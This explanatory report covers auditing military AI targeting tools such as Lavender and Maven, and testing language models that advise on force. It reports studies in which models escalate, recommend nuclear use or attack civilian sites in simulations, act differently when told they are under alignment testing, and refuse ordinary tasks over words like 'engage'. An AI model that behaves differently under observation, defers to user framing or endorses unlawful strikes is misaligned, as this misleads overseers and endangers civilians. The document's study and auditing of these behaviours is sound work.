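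Measuring how often a system wrongly flags civilians requires a set of people known to be civilians, which the developers may not have. Human Rights Watch describes a February 2023 presentation in which an Israeli intelligence officer explained a tool "for finding new terrorists". The tool appears to use positive unlabelled learning. The developers start with people the army already suspects, and the software searches for similar characteristics among everybody else, an unsorted mix of civilians and undiscovered fighters. Statisticians can estimate error rates from such data, but only by making assumptions about how the known cases were identified. An army knows most about the people it was already watching, so the known cases are unlikely to be typical of fighters in general. Human Rights Watch calls much of the process guesswork, which is a fair description where nobody has independently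 checked the results, though harsh on the technique itself.

### Small groups and unequal risk

A random sample of 300 would include only about 30 recommendations from the harbour, where precision was 70 per cent in the earlier example. If 21 of the 30 were correct, the range would run from about 52 to 83 per cent. The auditors would know that the system has a problem in the harbour, but not whether it is wrong there one time in six or nearly half the time.

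A sample can miss smaller groups altogether. Suppose that 15 of the month's 3,000 recommendations are ambulance garages and all 15 are wrong. The sample has about a one-in-five chance of containing none of them, and including or excluding them would change the overall precision by only half a percentage point. Auditors can avoid this by dividing the recommendations into groups first, drawing enough cases from each, say 150 from the harbour and all 15 garages, and weighting the results by group size when calculating the overall figure. They have to decide in advance which groups matter, and people who know the city will choose better than people who know only the software.

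Equal precision does not mean equal treatment either. If a system recommends 100 buildings in each of two districts and 10 in each are civilian, its precision is 90 per cent in both. But if the first district has 10,000 civilian buildings and the second has 500, a civilian building's risk of being wrongly recommended is one in 1,000 in the first and one in 50 in the second. Auditors cannot detect this difference from a sample of recommendations alone, because they also need to know how many civilian buildings each district has.

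Uneven risk often begins in the data. Human Rights Watch notes that Israel has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as "terrorist groups". It could not inspect the training data for Israel's targeting software, but warns that if developers used similarly broad definitions, the bias would carry over into the output. Language errors are a better-documented cause. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald, reports that an internal Israeli audit found that some tools for processing Arabic misunderstood key slang. Members of Hamas often used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and one person familiar with the software said it could not tell when people were talking about the fruit. An error like this affects anyone who uses the word. The auditors seem to have found the slang problem by testing the language tool separately. They would not have identified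 it from a single precision figure for the final target list.

### What the system left out

A sample of recommendations contains only things that the system recommended, so auditors cannot learn about misses from it. Suppose the city has 50,000 buildings that never appeared on the list, and 200 of them are weapons depots. To find any of them, the auditors would have to sample the unlisted buildings. Only one in 250 is a depot, so a sample of 300 would contain about one on average, and none about 30 per cent of the time. Auditors can save effort by concentrating on buildings that scored just below the threshold, but then they will overlook any depot that the system scored close to zero.

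A missed depot is mainly a military problem, but when the software's task is to detect civilians, a miss can get them killed. A soldier told the Post that one Israeli unit estimated the share of residents remaining in an area by dividing the number of phones connected to a nearby cell tower by the number of residents. A building at 25 per cent or less showed green, and a commander could then decide whether to bomb it. Suppose 500 of a district's 1,000 residents are still there, but half of those are young children without phones or adults whose batteries are flat. Only 250 phones connect to the tower, which gives 25 per cent, so the light is green although half the residents are at home.

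The fault affects every estimate in the same direction, so a bigger sample does not reduce it. Auditors would have to use other means, such as calling residents or watching the doors, to find out how many people were inside buildings that the software marked green.

### When the definition of a target is wrong

A sample check can also miss the error in the bakery case. If headquarters gives the analysts the system's own rule about lorries at night, they will mark the recommendation correct. The 90 per cent figure then measures how closely the software follows that rule. Checking all 3,000 cases would narrow the range around the figure but would not correct the mistake.

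Developers have had to choose such definitions. Manson told Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that in one early Maven project, Microsoft found it too hard to identify detailed types of object in drone video and settled on two classes, people and vehicles. Labelling a child "person" is correct under those classes, but it does not help anyone distinguish fighters from civilians. Manson added that this early case does not represent today's algorithms.

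To catch a wrong definition, auditors need a second set of judgements based on the law. A lawyer from outside the program could check whether the objects in 50 of the 270 "correct" cases met the legal test for a military objective. If the lawyer rejects ten of the 50, the definition is at fault.

### The Lavender sample check

The best-known sample check of a targeting system is one that the Israeli army reportedly carried out in October 2023. It is described in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation that relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender compared almost everyone in Gaza with known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and rated each person from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. They also said that the army chose the rating above which a person became a potential target.

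About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They found the system 90 per cent accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The sources said that, because of this result, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. Officers no longer had to examine why the system had marked a person or look at the underlying intelligence, and one said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target.

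The check had other weaknesses, but its sample was large enough for what it measured. With 200 cases, a result of 90 per cent has a range of about 85 to 93 per cent, and with 900 cases the range is about 88 to 92 per cent.

The accuracy measured in a sample depends on the rating threshold used to select targets. An officer identified as B. said that on days without enough targets, the army lowered the threshold. The people added look less like known militants, so more of them are likely to be civilians. If 90 per cent of the 10,000 people above the first threshold are correctly identified, and 60 per cent of the next 10,000 are, the combined list is 75 per cent correct. The army would have needed a new sample each time it lowered the threshold to know how accurate the list was.

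The error rate also depends on how the checkers defined a correct identification. Hamas governed Gaza as well as fighting there, so "affiliation with Hamas" can cover police officers and civil servants. +972 Magazine reports the result as affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere describes the other 10 per cent as people outside the military wing, which is a stricter test. A source who worked with the data scientists said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the staff who checked the sample used the term as loosely, they counted some civilians as correct identifications, and the true error rate was higher than 10 per cent.

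The most serious weakness is that the army relied on an overall error rate, although the rule on precautions applies to each target separately. One source described the reasoning as "you know that statistically it's fine". From the sample, the army could estimate that about ten in every hundred names on the list were wrong, but not which ones. By the sources' account, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. If the 10 per cent error rate held for all of them, 3,700 had been wrongly marked.

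The errors also followed a pattern. The sources said that those misidentified included relatives of militants, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. B. said that most mistakes came from phones that the target had given to a son, a brother or another man. A sample of several hundred cases would have given the staff a few dozen errors to sort by cause, which should have been enough to reveal this pattern. They could then have required officers to confirm who was using the phone, which would have removed many errors with modest effort. The army reportedly used the 10 per cent error rate to justify dropping a check, though it was a reason to design a better one.

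B. defended the system by saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious point, because grieving analysts make mistakes too. The army could have tested it by having analysts judge the same sample by the old procedure, but no such comparison has become public. According to the Post's sources, the old procedure required two pieces of human intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction. The army cut this to one at the start of the war, and some soldiers attacked without any. If human confirmation removed eight of every ten wrong names and kept all the right ones, a list that was 90 per cent correct would become about 98 per cent correct. The sample check measured the software without that step, so it could not show how much accuracy would be lost by dropping it.

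The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes most of this. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that the database is not a list of people it may attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful. The IDF told the Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced civilian harm and made the process more accurate.

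The army's denial of any prediction is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, though Human Rights Watch says only that the tool in it was either Lavender or one built on the same technology. The two accounts of verification may both be accurate, since the army describes its directives and the officers describe what they did. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence research institute RUSI, cautions that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the army opens its systems to inspection. The army's replies to the Guardian and the Post do not give an error rate. Knowing the sample size, the definition the checkers used and the threshold at the time would resolve much of the dispute.

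### Maven's accuracy figures

Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 put Project Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Military Times was still quoting these figures in March 2026.

The share of Maven's targets that are wrong cannot be worked out from the 60 per cent figure alone, though people often take it to be 40 per cent. Suppose the test images contained 100 vehicles and Maven correctly identified 60. If it also labelled ten other things as vehicles, its precision (the share of its labels that were correct) would be 86 per cent. If it labelled 140 other things as vehicles, its precision would be 30 per cent. Either result could be reported as 60 per cent "accuracy", so an auditor would need to know the number of false labels.

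The same ambiguity may explain why early reports about Maven disagree. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relays a claim that the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy a week after combat trials began in the Middle East. Kraus, summarising Manson's book, says that more than half of the detections were wrong in early use in Somalia. The reports cover different places, but both figures could be true of a single system. An algorithm that finds 80 of 100 objects and adds 90 false detections has found 80 per cent of the objects and is wrong more than half the time. Manson's description of the first algorithms fits this pattern. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, she says they were "picking up everything", and that the labels flickered on and off until analysts stopped using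 them.

An average score also depends on the mix of conditions in the test. If Maven scored 60 per cent overall but 30 per cent on the third of images that showed bad weather, it would have scored about 75 per cent on the rest. The average would mislead both a commander in a foggy winter and one in a desert. Performance in a given condition can also improve as developers collect data. Manson told Bateman that when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms were not adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks, and that the Americans gathered new images and had companies retrain the software, sometimes overnight.

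The comparison with human analysts is the most useful part of the 2024 data because it provides a baseline for the 60 per cent. But Maven is meant to help analysts, so the relevant test would compare analysts working alone with analysts using Maven, on the same images and with the same time limit. Analysts using Maven could beat 84 per cent if they and the software tend to miss different things, but they could do worse than analysts alone if they simply accept its labels.

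The 2024 figures also cover only object recognition. By 2026 the Maven Smart System was combining about 179 data feeds and also using language models. According to Bateman and Manson's interview, the language models speed up the steps that lead to a decision rather than find targets in images, so an auditor cannot check their work by counting vehicles in photographs.

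## Testing how language models advise on the use of force

A language model that advises on the use of force answers in prose, and an auditor has no ground truth to check the advice against. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) gives a typical task: the US military's European Command could enter data on recent Russian troop movements and ask a model for ways to deter an attack. One answer might propose moving an air-defence battery, another a private warning to Moscow. Even after the crisis, nobody would know how it would have gone under the option the commander rejected. Two answers can also give the same advice in different words.

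Testers convert a model's advice into results they can count. They script a crisis, offer the model a fixed list of actions and record how often it picks the violent ones. They repeat or reword a question and record how often the answer changes. They ask questions about the law of armed conflict whose answers can be checked against a manual. Or they let the model write freely and have people or other models grade the text against a checklist.

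### Crises played out by models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment that used the scripted method. Eight copies of the same model each ran a fictional country for 14 turns. On every turn, each copy chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The team tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training. Each model played ten times from each of three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

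The team then gave each action a score of −2 for de-escalation, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violent escalation or 60 for a nuclear strike. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. All five models escalated in some form, and none showed statistically significant de-escalation. Some scores jumped by more than half in a single turn. Nuclear strikes made up about 7 per cent of GPT-4-Base's actions and about 0.2 per cent of those of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat. GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none.

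The weights in this escalation score are a matter of judgement. One nuclear strike counts as much as 15 acts of posturing, and 30 friendly gestures cancel it out. Rivera and colleagues repeated the scoring with two other scales, and any auditor who uses a single escalation score should do the same. They called their work a proof of concept, and the models they tested are long out of date.

Newer models have not escalated less in this kind of game. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players announced an intended action and then secretly chose a real one, which could be different. Each model played 14 times, counting a game against itself twice. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 12 of those 14, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in 9. No model chose any of the eight available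 concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in one of the six times it played a side without a deadline, and in all eight times it played with one. An auditor who had run only the games without deadlines would have called the model restrained. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. To imitate accidents, his simulation also sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because the simulation had replaced a less violent, though already extreme, choice.

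### Asking the same question again

The largest recent test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), uses single questions instead of a game. Its 151 scenarios were written at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that builds planning software for the US military. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state faces a crisis and the model recommends one of five courses: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The eight models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. Each answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order.

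Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers to the crisis questions, far below the 64 to 86 per cent that Payne found. Part of the gap arises because Payne's figure counts whole games, which lasted about 16 turns on average, rather than single answers. A model with an independent 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of such games. The rest of the gap probably comes from having the models play a leader who is losing to an opponent. A model's rate of recommending nuclear weapons depends on the set-up, so neither figure holds in general.

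For an auditor, the more useful result is that the models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five runs agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. For 24 per cent of prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. An officer who asks only once would not see that asking again could produce a different answer. Stable answers are not necessarily safe, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

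The answers also changed with the prompt. Across all models, 31 per cent of answers included a nuclear threat or nuclear use when the model advised North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines. They also added sentences stating that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This raised the share of such answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The change is a rough test of whether a model goes along with the user's framing, but a threat to survival is a relevant fact, so some movement may be reasonable. An auditor would learn more from adding a sentence that only applies pressure, such as "the minister expects a firm response".

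Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning should not change a model's advice. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) tested this on free text by estimating how close two passages are in meaning. For most of the models studied, rewording the prompt could change the advice more than the randomness in the model's sampling did. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

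Models may also behave differently when they recognise that someone is testing them. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each scenario set the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost to high or low, giving 32 combinations, and each model rated every combination ten times. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the top. Willingness fell for every model, and the average dropped from 20.7 to 7.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went from 26.8 to almost zero.

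On average, the sentence mentioning the test hardly changed the relative weight the models gave to civilian deaths. It reduced the weight they gave to success and domestic support, the two reasons in favour of war. An auditor who recorded only the average score would have missed this. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone, and he cannot tell which words in the sentence had the effect. The sentence may have worked as a hint about the desired answer. The version without it was hardly realistic either, so the difference between the models' behaviour in tests and in real use remains unknown. He recommends that auditors run the same scenarios with and without an open mention of the test and report both results.

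### Knowing the law and applying it

Questions about the law seem easier to mark. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on rules from US military texts on the law of war, the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may use force) and professional ethics. Language models turned these rules into 519 multiple-choice questions, which people then checked. Of the 21 models tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 did best, with average scores of 95.4 per cent, while Mistral 7B scored 81.1 per cent.

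One of the published questions describes an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct option, out of three, restates the proportionality rule, so the model never has to decide whether 15 deaths would be excessive, which a commander would need to know. A high score therefore shows that a model can recognise a rule. A low score is more informative, because a model that cannot pick the right rule from three options is unlikely to apply it.

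In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models in a setting closer to practical use. They built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, replaced the names with labels such as "Nation A", and asked nine models for a course of action. The scenarios included legal problems, such as human shields or a military objective beside a protected building. Three experts in military law wrote checklists, which three language models used to mark the answers by majority vote.

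| Model | Legally compliant decisions | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Disproportionate force accounted for 38 per cent of the violations and attacks on protected sites for 27 per cent. The last three models are small enough to run on a laptop in the field, and they often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. When the researchers compressed Llama-3.2-3B further to save memory, its compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent, so an army that intends to use a compressed model has to test the compressed version.

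The ranking in the table depends on how one counts refusals. The compliance figures appear to cover only the scenarios that a model answered. If each refusal counted as a failure, and every scenario carried the same number of legal problems, GPT-5.4 Pro would fall from second place to fifth. Johns and colleagues do count every refusal as a failure, because their questions concern lawful conduct. They found that ordinary military words such as "engage" seemed to set off some refusals. But declining to plan an unlawful attack is the right response, so an auditor has to judge refusals case by case.

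The test has three weaknesses. The three models that marked the answers, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also being tested. A model that overlooks a clinic when it gives advice may overlook it again when it marks, although a checklist that names the clinic makes this less likely. Human lawyers could check for this by re-marking a random sample of the answers. The anonymous labels may also have failed to hide which conflict a scenario came from. The three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, which suggests that they recognised it from the details. They may then also have recalled how it ended and what courts said about it. Li and colleagues discarded scenarios that models could recite, but their statistical check for memorised material covered only the open models. Finally, 136 scenarios are too few to reveal a fault that occurs once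 in 1,000 answers.

Compliance can also decline over the course of a crisis, which a test that asks a single question cannot show. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 multi-turn simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models attacked civilian objects, Llama an average of 3.47 times per simulation and Gemini 0.90 times. The average number of civilian casualties implied by the models' chosen strikes rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late turns.

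### Auditing a legal justification that a model has drafted

How language models advise on the use of force has become a practical question with the US campaign against Iran in 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Maven Smart System has included Anthropic's language model, Claude, since late 2024. Anthropic is now in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on Claude's use. Commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. The Decoder cites a Washington Post report that the system suggested hundreds of targets with coordinates and priorities, and a Guardian report that it uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike.

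Claude may have played a smaller part in this than the headlines imply. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) argues that Maven, the system around Claude, matters more, and that commentators were mistaken to treat Claude as the main driver of targeting. An auditor would therefore first find out which component produced each part of a recommendation, because a coordinate copied from an old database needs a different remedy from one that a language model has garbled.

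The auditor would test the ranking next. In the invented city, the auditor could give the model the day's 100 recommendations 20 times, in a different order each time. If a warehouse comes fifth in one run and sixtieth in another, its rank is useless to the commander. This is a realistic worry because, in one group of Jensen and colleagues' questions, Llama 4 Maverick chose the second of two options 65 per cent of the time, although the order was random. The auditor would also count the entries before and after ranking to find any that the model had dropped or invented, and check every coordinate against its source. The auditor would then add a fact that ought to matter, such as a new clinic next door to the warehouse, and see whether the ranking or the model's stated reasons change.

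A fluent legal justification for attacking the bakery could still be wrong in its facts (lorries come at night), its statement of the rule (a military objective must make an effective contribution to military action), its application of the rule to the facts, or its conclusion. Multiple-choice tests cover only the rule, which models probably get right most often. To check the facts, the auditor has to trace each factual sentence to a dated record and treat any without one as invented. To check the application, a lawyer has to ask whether night deliveries show a military use at all, how many people live upstairs, and whether an attack at another hour would endanger fewer of them.

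The auditor also needs cases in which the right answer is no. In a hypothetical example, two lawyers assess 200 target files without seeing what the model wrote, and agree on all of them. In practice they would disagree on some, especially about proportionality, and the auditor should report those separately.

| Lawyers' finding | Files | Files for which the model wrote that the attack was lawful |
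|---|---|---|
| Lawful | 100 | 98 |
| Unlawful | 60 | 9 |
| Not enough information | 40 | 22 |

If the model's only other errors were the two lawful files it turned down, it agreed with the lawyers on 167 of 200 files, or about 84 per cent. The alarming result is in the last row, where the model supplied a justification for more than half of the files that lacked the necessary information. Under the rule on precautions, those files most need further checking.

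Chupilkin's method of varying one fact at a time suits this task. The auditor takes a file with two civilians nearby and changes the number to 60, leaving everything else the same. If the model's answer still calls the harm proportionate, in much the same words, its proportionality paragraph does not reflect the civilian count. The auditor can also add a line stating that the commander has already approved the strike. Approval does not affect whether the strike is lawful, so a model that becomes more likely to justify the attack is adjusting its answer to suit the user.

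Even a sound justification does not explain why the building is on the list. Chupilkin cites earlier research in which models' explanations left out cues that had affected their answers. If Maven ranked the bakery highly because of a phone signal but the language model wrote about lorries, a lawyer who checked the paragraph would be checking the wrong reason. The auditor needs the data behind the ranking as well as the text.

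### How much simulations say about supervised use

Supporters of these systems can reply that the crisis experiments are weak evidence of how a model behaves under supervision. Rivera and colleagues included no people in their experiments, and Payne's models played heads of state. A staff officer who asks for five options may want an aggressive one among them, and is free to reject it. Jensen and colleagues write that single multiple-choice questions do not approximate real use, since a model cannot ask for more information or suggest consulting an ally. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of the crisis prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all the topics tested, models that chose it mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them.

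The tested models also differ from the ones that armed forces use. Testers have no classified data to give them, and a one-paragraph scenario is a poor substitute for the many data feeds that reach Maven. Drinkall says that his results do not predict how versions adapted for military use will behave. One such version is Defense Llama, which Scale AI made by further training a Meta model. Extra training could make a model more careful about the law, or it could remove useful refusals. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base shows how much training can affect behaviour.

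The reply is right about the rates, because Payne's games do not show that an officer who consults GPT-5.2 will usually be advised to use nuclear weapons. It is much weaker against the comparisons. If the same facts in different words produce different advice, the advice depends partly on wording, whoever takes the final decision. Supervision helps when advice looks wrong, but not with this instability, because the officer normally sees one answer and has nothing to compare it with. The public tests are therefore good grounds for demanding the same checks on the model an army actually fields, with its own data and instructions, but poor grounds for predicting the results.

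These experiments do not test human supervision. Rivera and colleagues also worry about automation bias, but their simulations could not measure it. As with Maven's labels, researchers would have to compare staff officers who have the model's help with staff officers who face the same crisis without it.

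## Auditing the people who use the recommendations

Suppose the system in the invented city improves until 96 of every 100 recommendations are correct. Its daily list still includes four civilian objects. If the intelligence officer examines the evidence for every entry, most of those four may never reach the commander, but all four will if the officer approves the list unread. The software is the same in both cases, so auditors can tell the cases apart only by studying the officer.

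### Why people stop checking

Automation bias leads people to accept a machine's output unchecked, which causes two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when an officer approves the bakery although the image shows trays of bread. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no prompt, as when an officer overlooks a clinic beside a weapons depot because the software did not flag it.

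*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes two explanations for the bias. People save mental effort where they can, and accepting a ready-made answer takes less effort. They may also defer to a machine to protect themselves from guilt, because a wrong decision then seems partly the fault of the software and of whoever ordered its use. Researchers call this moral buffering.

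Good software can make the problem worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. An officer who has found nothing wrong in 200 files has little reason to check the next one. Suppose a system's precision is 90 per cent and its reviewers catch nine in ten errors. Of every 100 recommendations, ten are wrong and one wrong target gets through. An update then raises precision to 98 per cent, but the reviewers relax and catch only a quarter of the errors. Two recommendations in 100 are now wrong and on average 1.5 get through, so the headquarters attacks more civilian objects even though the software has improved.

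People also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, and reject correct advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the Vincennes crew, who rejected their computer's correct readout. An auditor therefore cannot assume that the officer who rejects the most recommendations is the most careful.

### Times, approvals and overrides

The easiest evidence to collect about reviewers comes from the system's logs, which can record when an officer opened each recommendation and what the officer decided.

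An officer might spend 20 seconds on each of the city's 100 daily recommendations. If it takes at least three minutes to open the images, read the intercepted messages and check the map for one recommendation, the auditor can conclude that the officer did not do all three. A file can stay open while nobody reads it, so auditors can use timings to rule out a proper check but not to confirm one.

Timings also help an auditor judge whether the headquarters has enough staff. At three minutes each, checking 100 recommendations takes five hours. Checking 5,000 targets a day, the Maven Smart System's reported capacity, would take 250 hours, or about 31 officers working eight-hour shifts. A headquarters that assigns two officers to that work has made proper checking impossible, however conscientious they are. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a 20-person US Army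 team using Maven did targeting work that had required 2,000 people in 2003. Much of the saving may come from automating tasks that nobody needs to do by hand. An auditor would still ask which of the 2,000 used to question targets, and who does so now.

The approval rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers accept, and the override rate is the share they reject or change. If reviewers must either accept or override each recommendation, the two rates add up to 100 per cent, so the auditor needs to report only one. An approval rate of 99 per cent could mean that reviewers accept recommendations without checking them, or that the system is nearly always right. The auditor cannot tell which without knowing how many of the recommendations were wrong.

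A low override rate can also reflect how the headquarters works. Johnson (2026), in *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, proposes mandatory override mechanisms as a safeguard. An auditor would check that rejecting a target removes it from the list, and that officers do not face extra work because they must justify rejections but not approvals.

### Planting errors

Auditors can supply the missing ground truth by planting errors. They add false recommendations to the list and record which ones reviewers reject. The share rejected is the catch rate.

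In an invented exercise, four teams each review the same 1,000 recommendations. Auditors have planted 40 errors, and the other 960 recommendations are correct.

| Team | Planted errors caught | Correct recommendations rejected | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 10 | 0 | 99% | 25% |
| Careful | 40 | 0 | 96% | 100% |
| Rejects 40 at random | 2 | 38 | 96% | 5% |
| Suspicious of everything | 40 | 360 | 60% | 100% |

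The hasty team approves 990 recommendations and catches a quarter of the errors, while the careful team approves 960 and catches all of them. Their approval rates differ by only three percentage points, so a commander who watched only that rate would hardly notice the difference. The team that rejects at random has the same approval rate as the careful team, so an officer who knows that headquarters distrusts high approval rates can lower the rate by rejecting a few targets without reading them. The last team catches every error, but it also rejects more than a third of the genuine targets. Auditors therefore need to report the catch rate together with the share of correct recommendations that reviewers reject.

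Forty planted errors give only a rough estimate of a team's catch rate. The hasty team's true rate probably lies between about 14 and 40 per cent. By the rule of three, the careful team could still be missing up to about 7 errors in every 100.

The result also depends on which errors the auditors plant. Reviewers will catch a mistaken strike on a hospital with a red cross on its roof more easily than one on a man who has inherited a militant's old phone, reportedly a common cause of Lavender's mistakes. The auditors should therefore copy the system's known faults and report a catch rate for each. They should also check whether a reviewer could have noticed each error from the information on the screen. If a school is missing from the database, the image is old and the software shows no other source, even a careful reviewer will approve the strike. Newer data would help in that case, but retraining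 the reviewer would not.

Planted errors belong in exercises because somebody may bomb a false target on a live list. Auditors could program the software to withdraw each planted error after approval, but if that failed even once, people could die. Reviewers would also lose time they need for checking real targets, and a commander who knew the list contained fakes might dismiss a genuine warning as part of the test.

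Exercises leave out much of what makes checking difficult in war. Reviewers in an exercise have usually slept, and they are not afraid that missing a rocket launcher will kill their friends. No commander is pressing them for more targets, whereas Lavender's users reportedly worked under such pressure that the army lowered the threshold when targets ran short. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, notes that automation bias increases under pressure and stress. Auditors cannot recreate the fear, but they can imitate some of the other conditions by testing at the end of a night shift or setting a quota.

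Reviewers who know they are in a test also look harder for mistakes, and meeting one in every 25 cases keeps them alert. They therefore probably catch a larger share of mistakes in an exercise than they would in war. A catch rate of 25 per cent in a quiet classroom is strong evidence of a problem, but a rate of 100 per cent would not show as reliably that there is none.

### The Australian experiments

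*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker et al., 2026) reports a 2024 experiment on whether on-screen labels change decisions to shoot. Each of 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy played a gunner in a shelter 500 metres away, protecting colleagues with a remotely controlled weapon. Their orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which a person appeared and produced either a weapon or a harmless object, and could click a mouse to shoot.

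Some clips carried labels that imitated those of Athena AI, the Australian tool described earlier. Some labels were right and some were wrong, and the other clips had none. In the first round, with 54 trainees, the labels seemed to have no effect. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need the labels, so they darkened and blurred it for a second round with 27 other trainees.

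The share of correct decisions fell from 77.6 per cent with clear footage to 69.4 per cent with blurred footage. The labels made no statistically significant difference in either round. The object the person held mattered much more. In one series of clips, the object was either a rifle or an oddly shaped camera. According to the researchers' statistical model, a trainee who saw a figure in military clothing with a camera and a wrong label had a 68 per cent chance of shooting in clear footage and an 80 per cent chance in blurred footage.

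Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues write that trainees did better when the right decision was to hold fire. For clear footage, they report 96.1 per cent correct, against 68.9 per cent when the right decision was to shoot. These figures fit their other results only if 96.1 per cent of the decisions to hold fire were correct and 68.9 per cent of the decisions to shoot were. On that reading, the trainees fired too readily rather than hesitating too much, and about three in ten of their shots were at someone who was no threat. Most trainees who decided wrongly believed they had decided correctly, so an auditor who relied on interviews would have learned little about their errors.

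The researchers conclude that some of the ethical worry about such software is premature, and so is some of the optimism. The experiment only weakly supports either claim. Half the labels in the full set of clips were wrong, and the briefing had warned trainees that labels could be wrong. Many said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. Ignoring software that is wrong half the time is good judgement, but it is little evidence of how people treat software that is right 95 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest making the labels about 80 per cent reliable in future tests.

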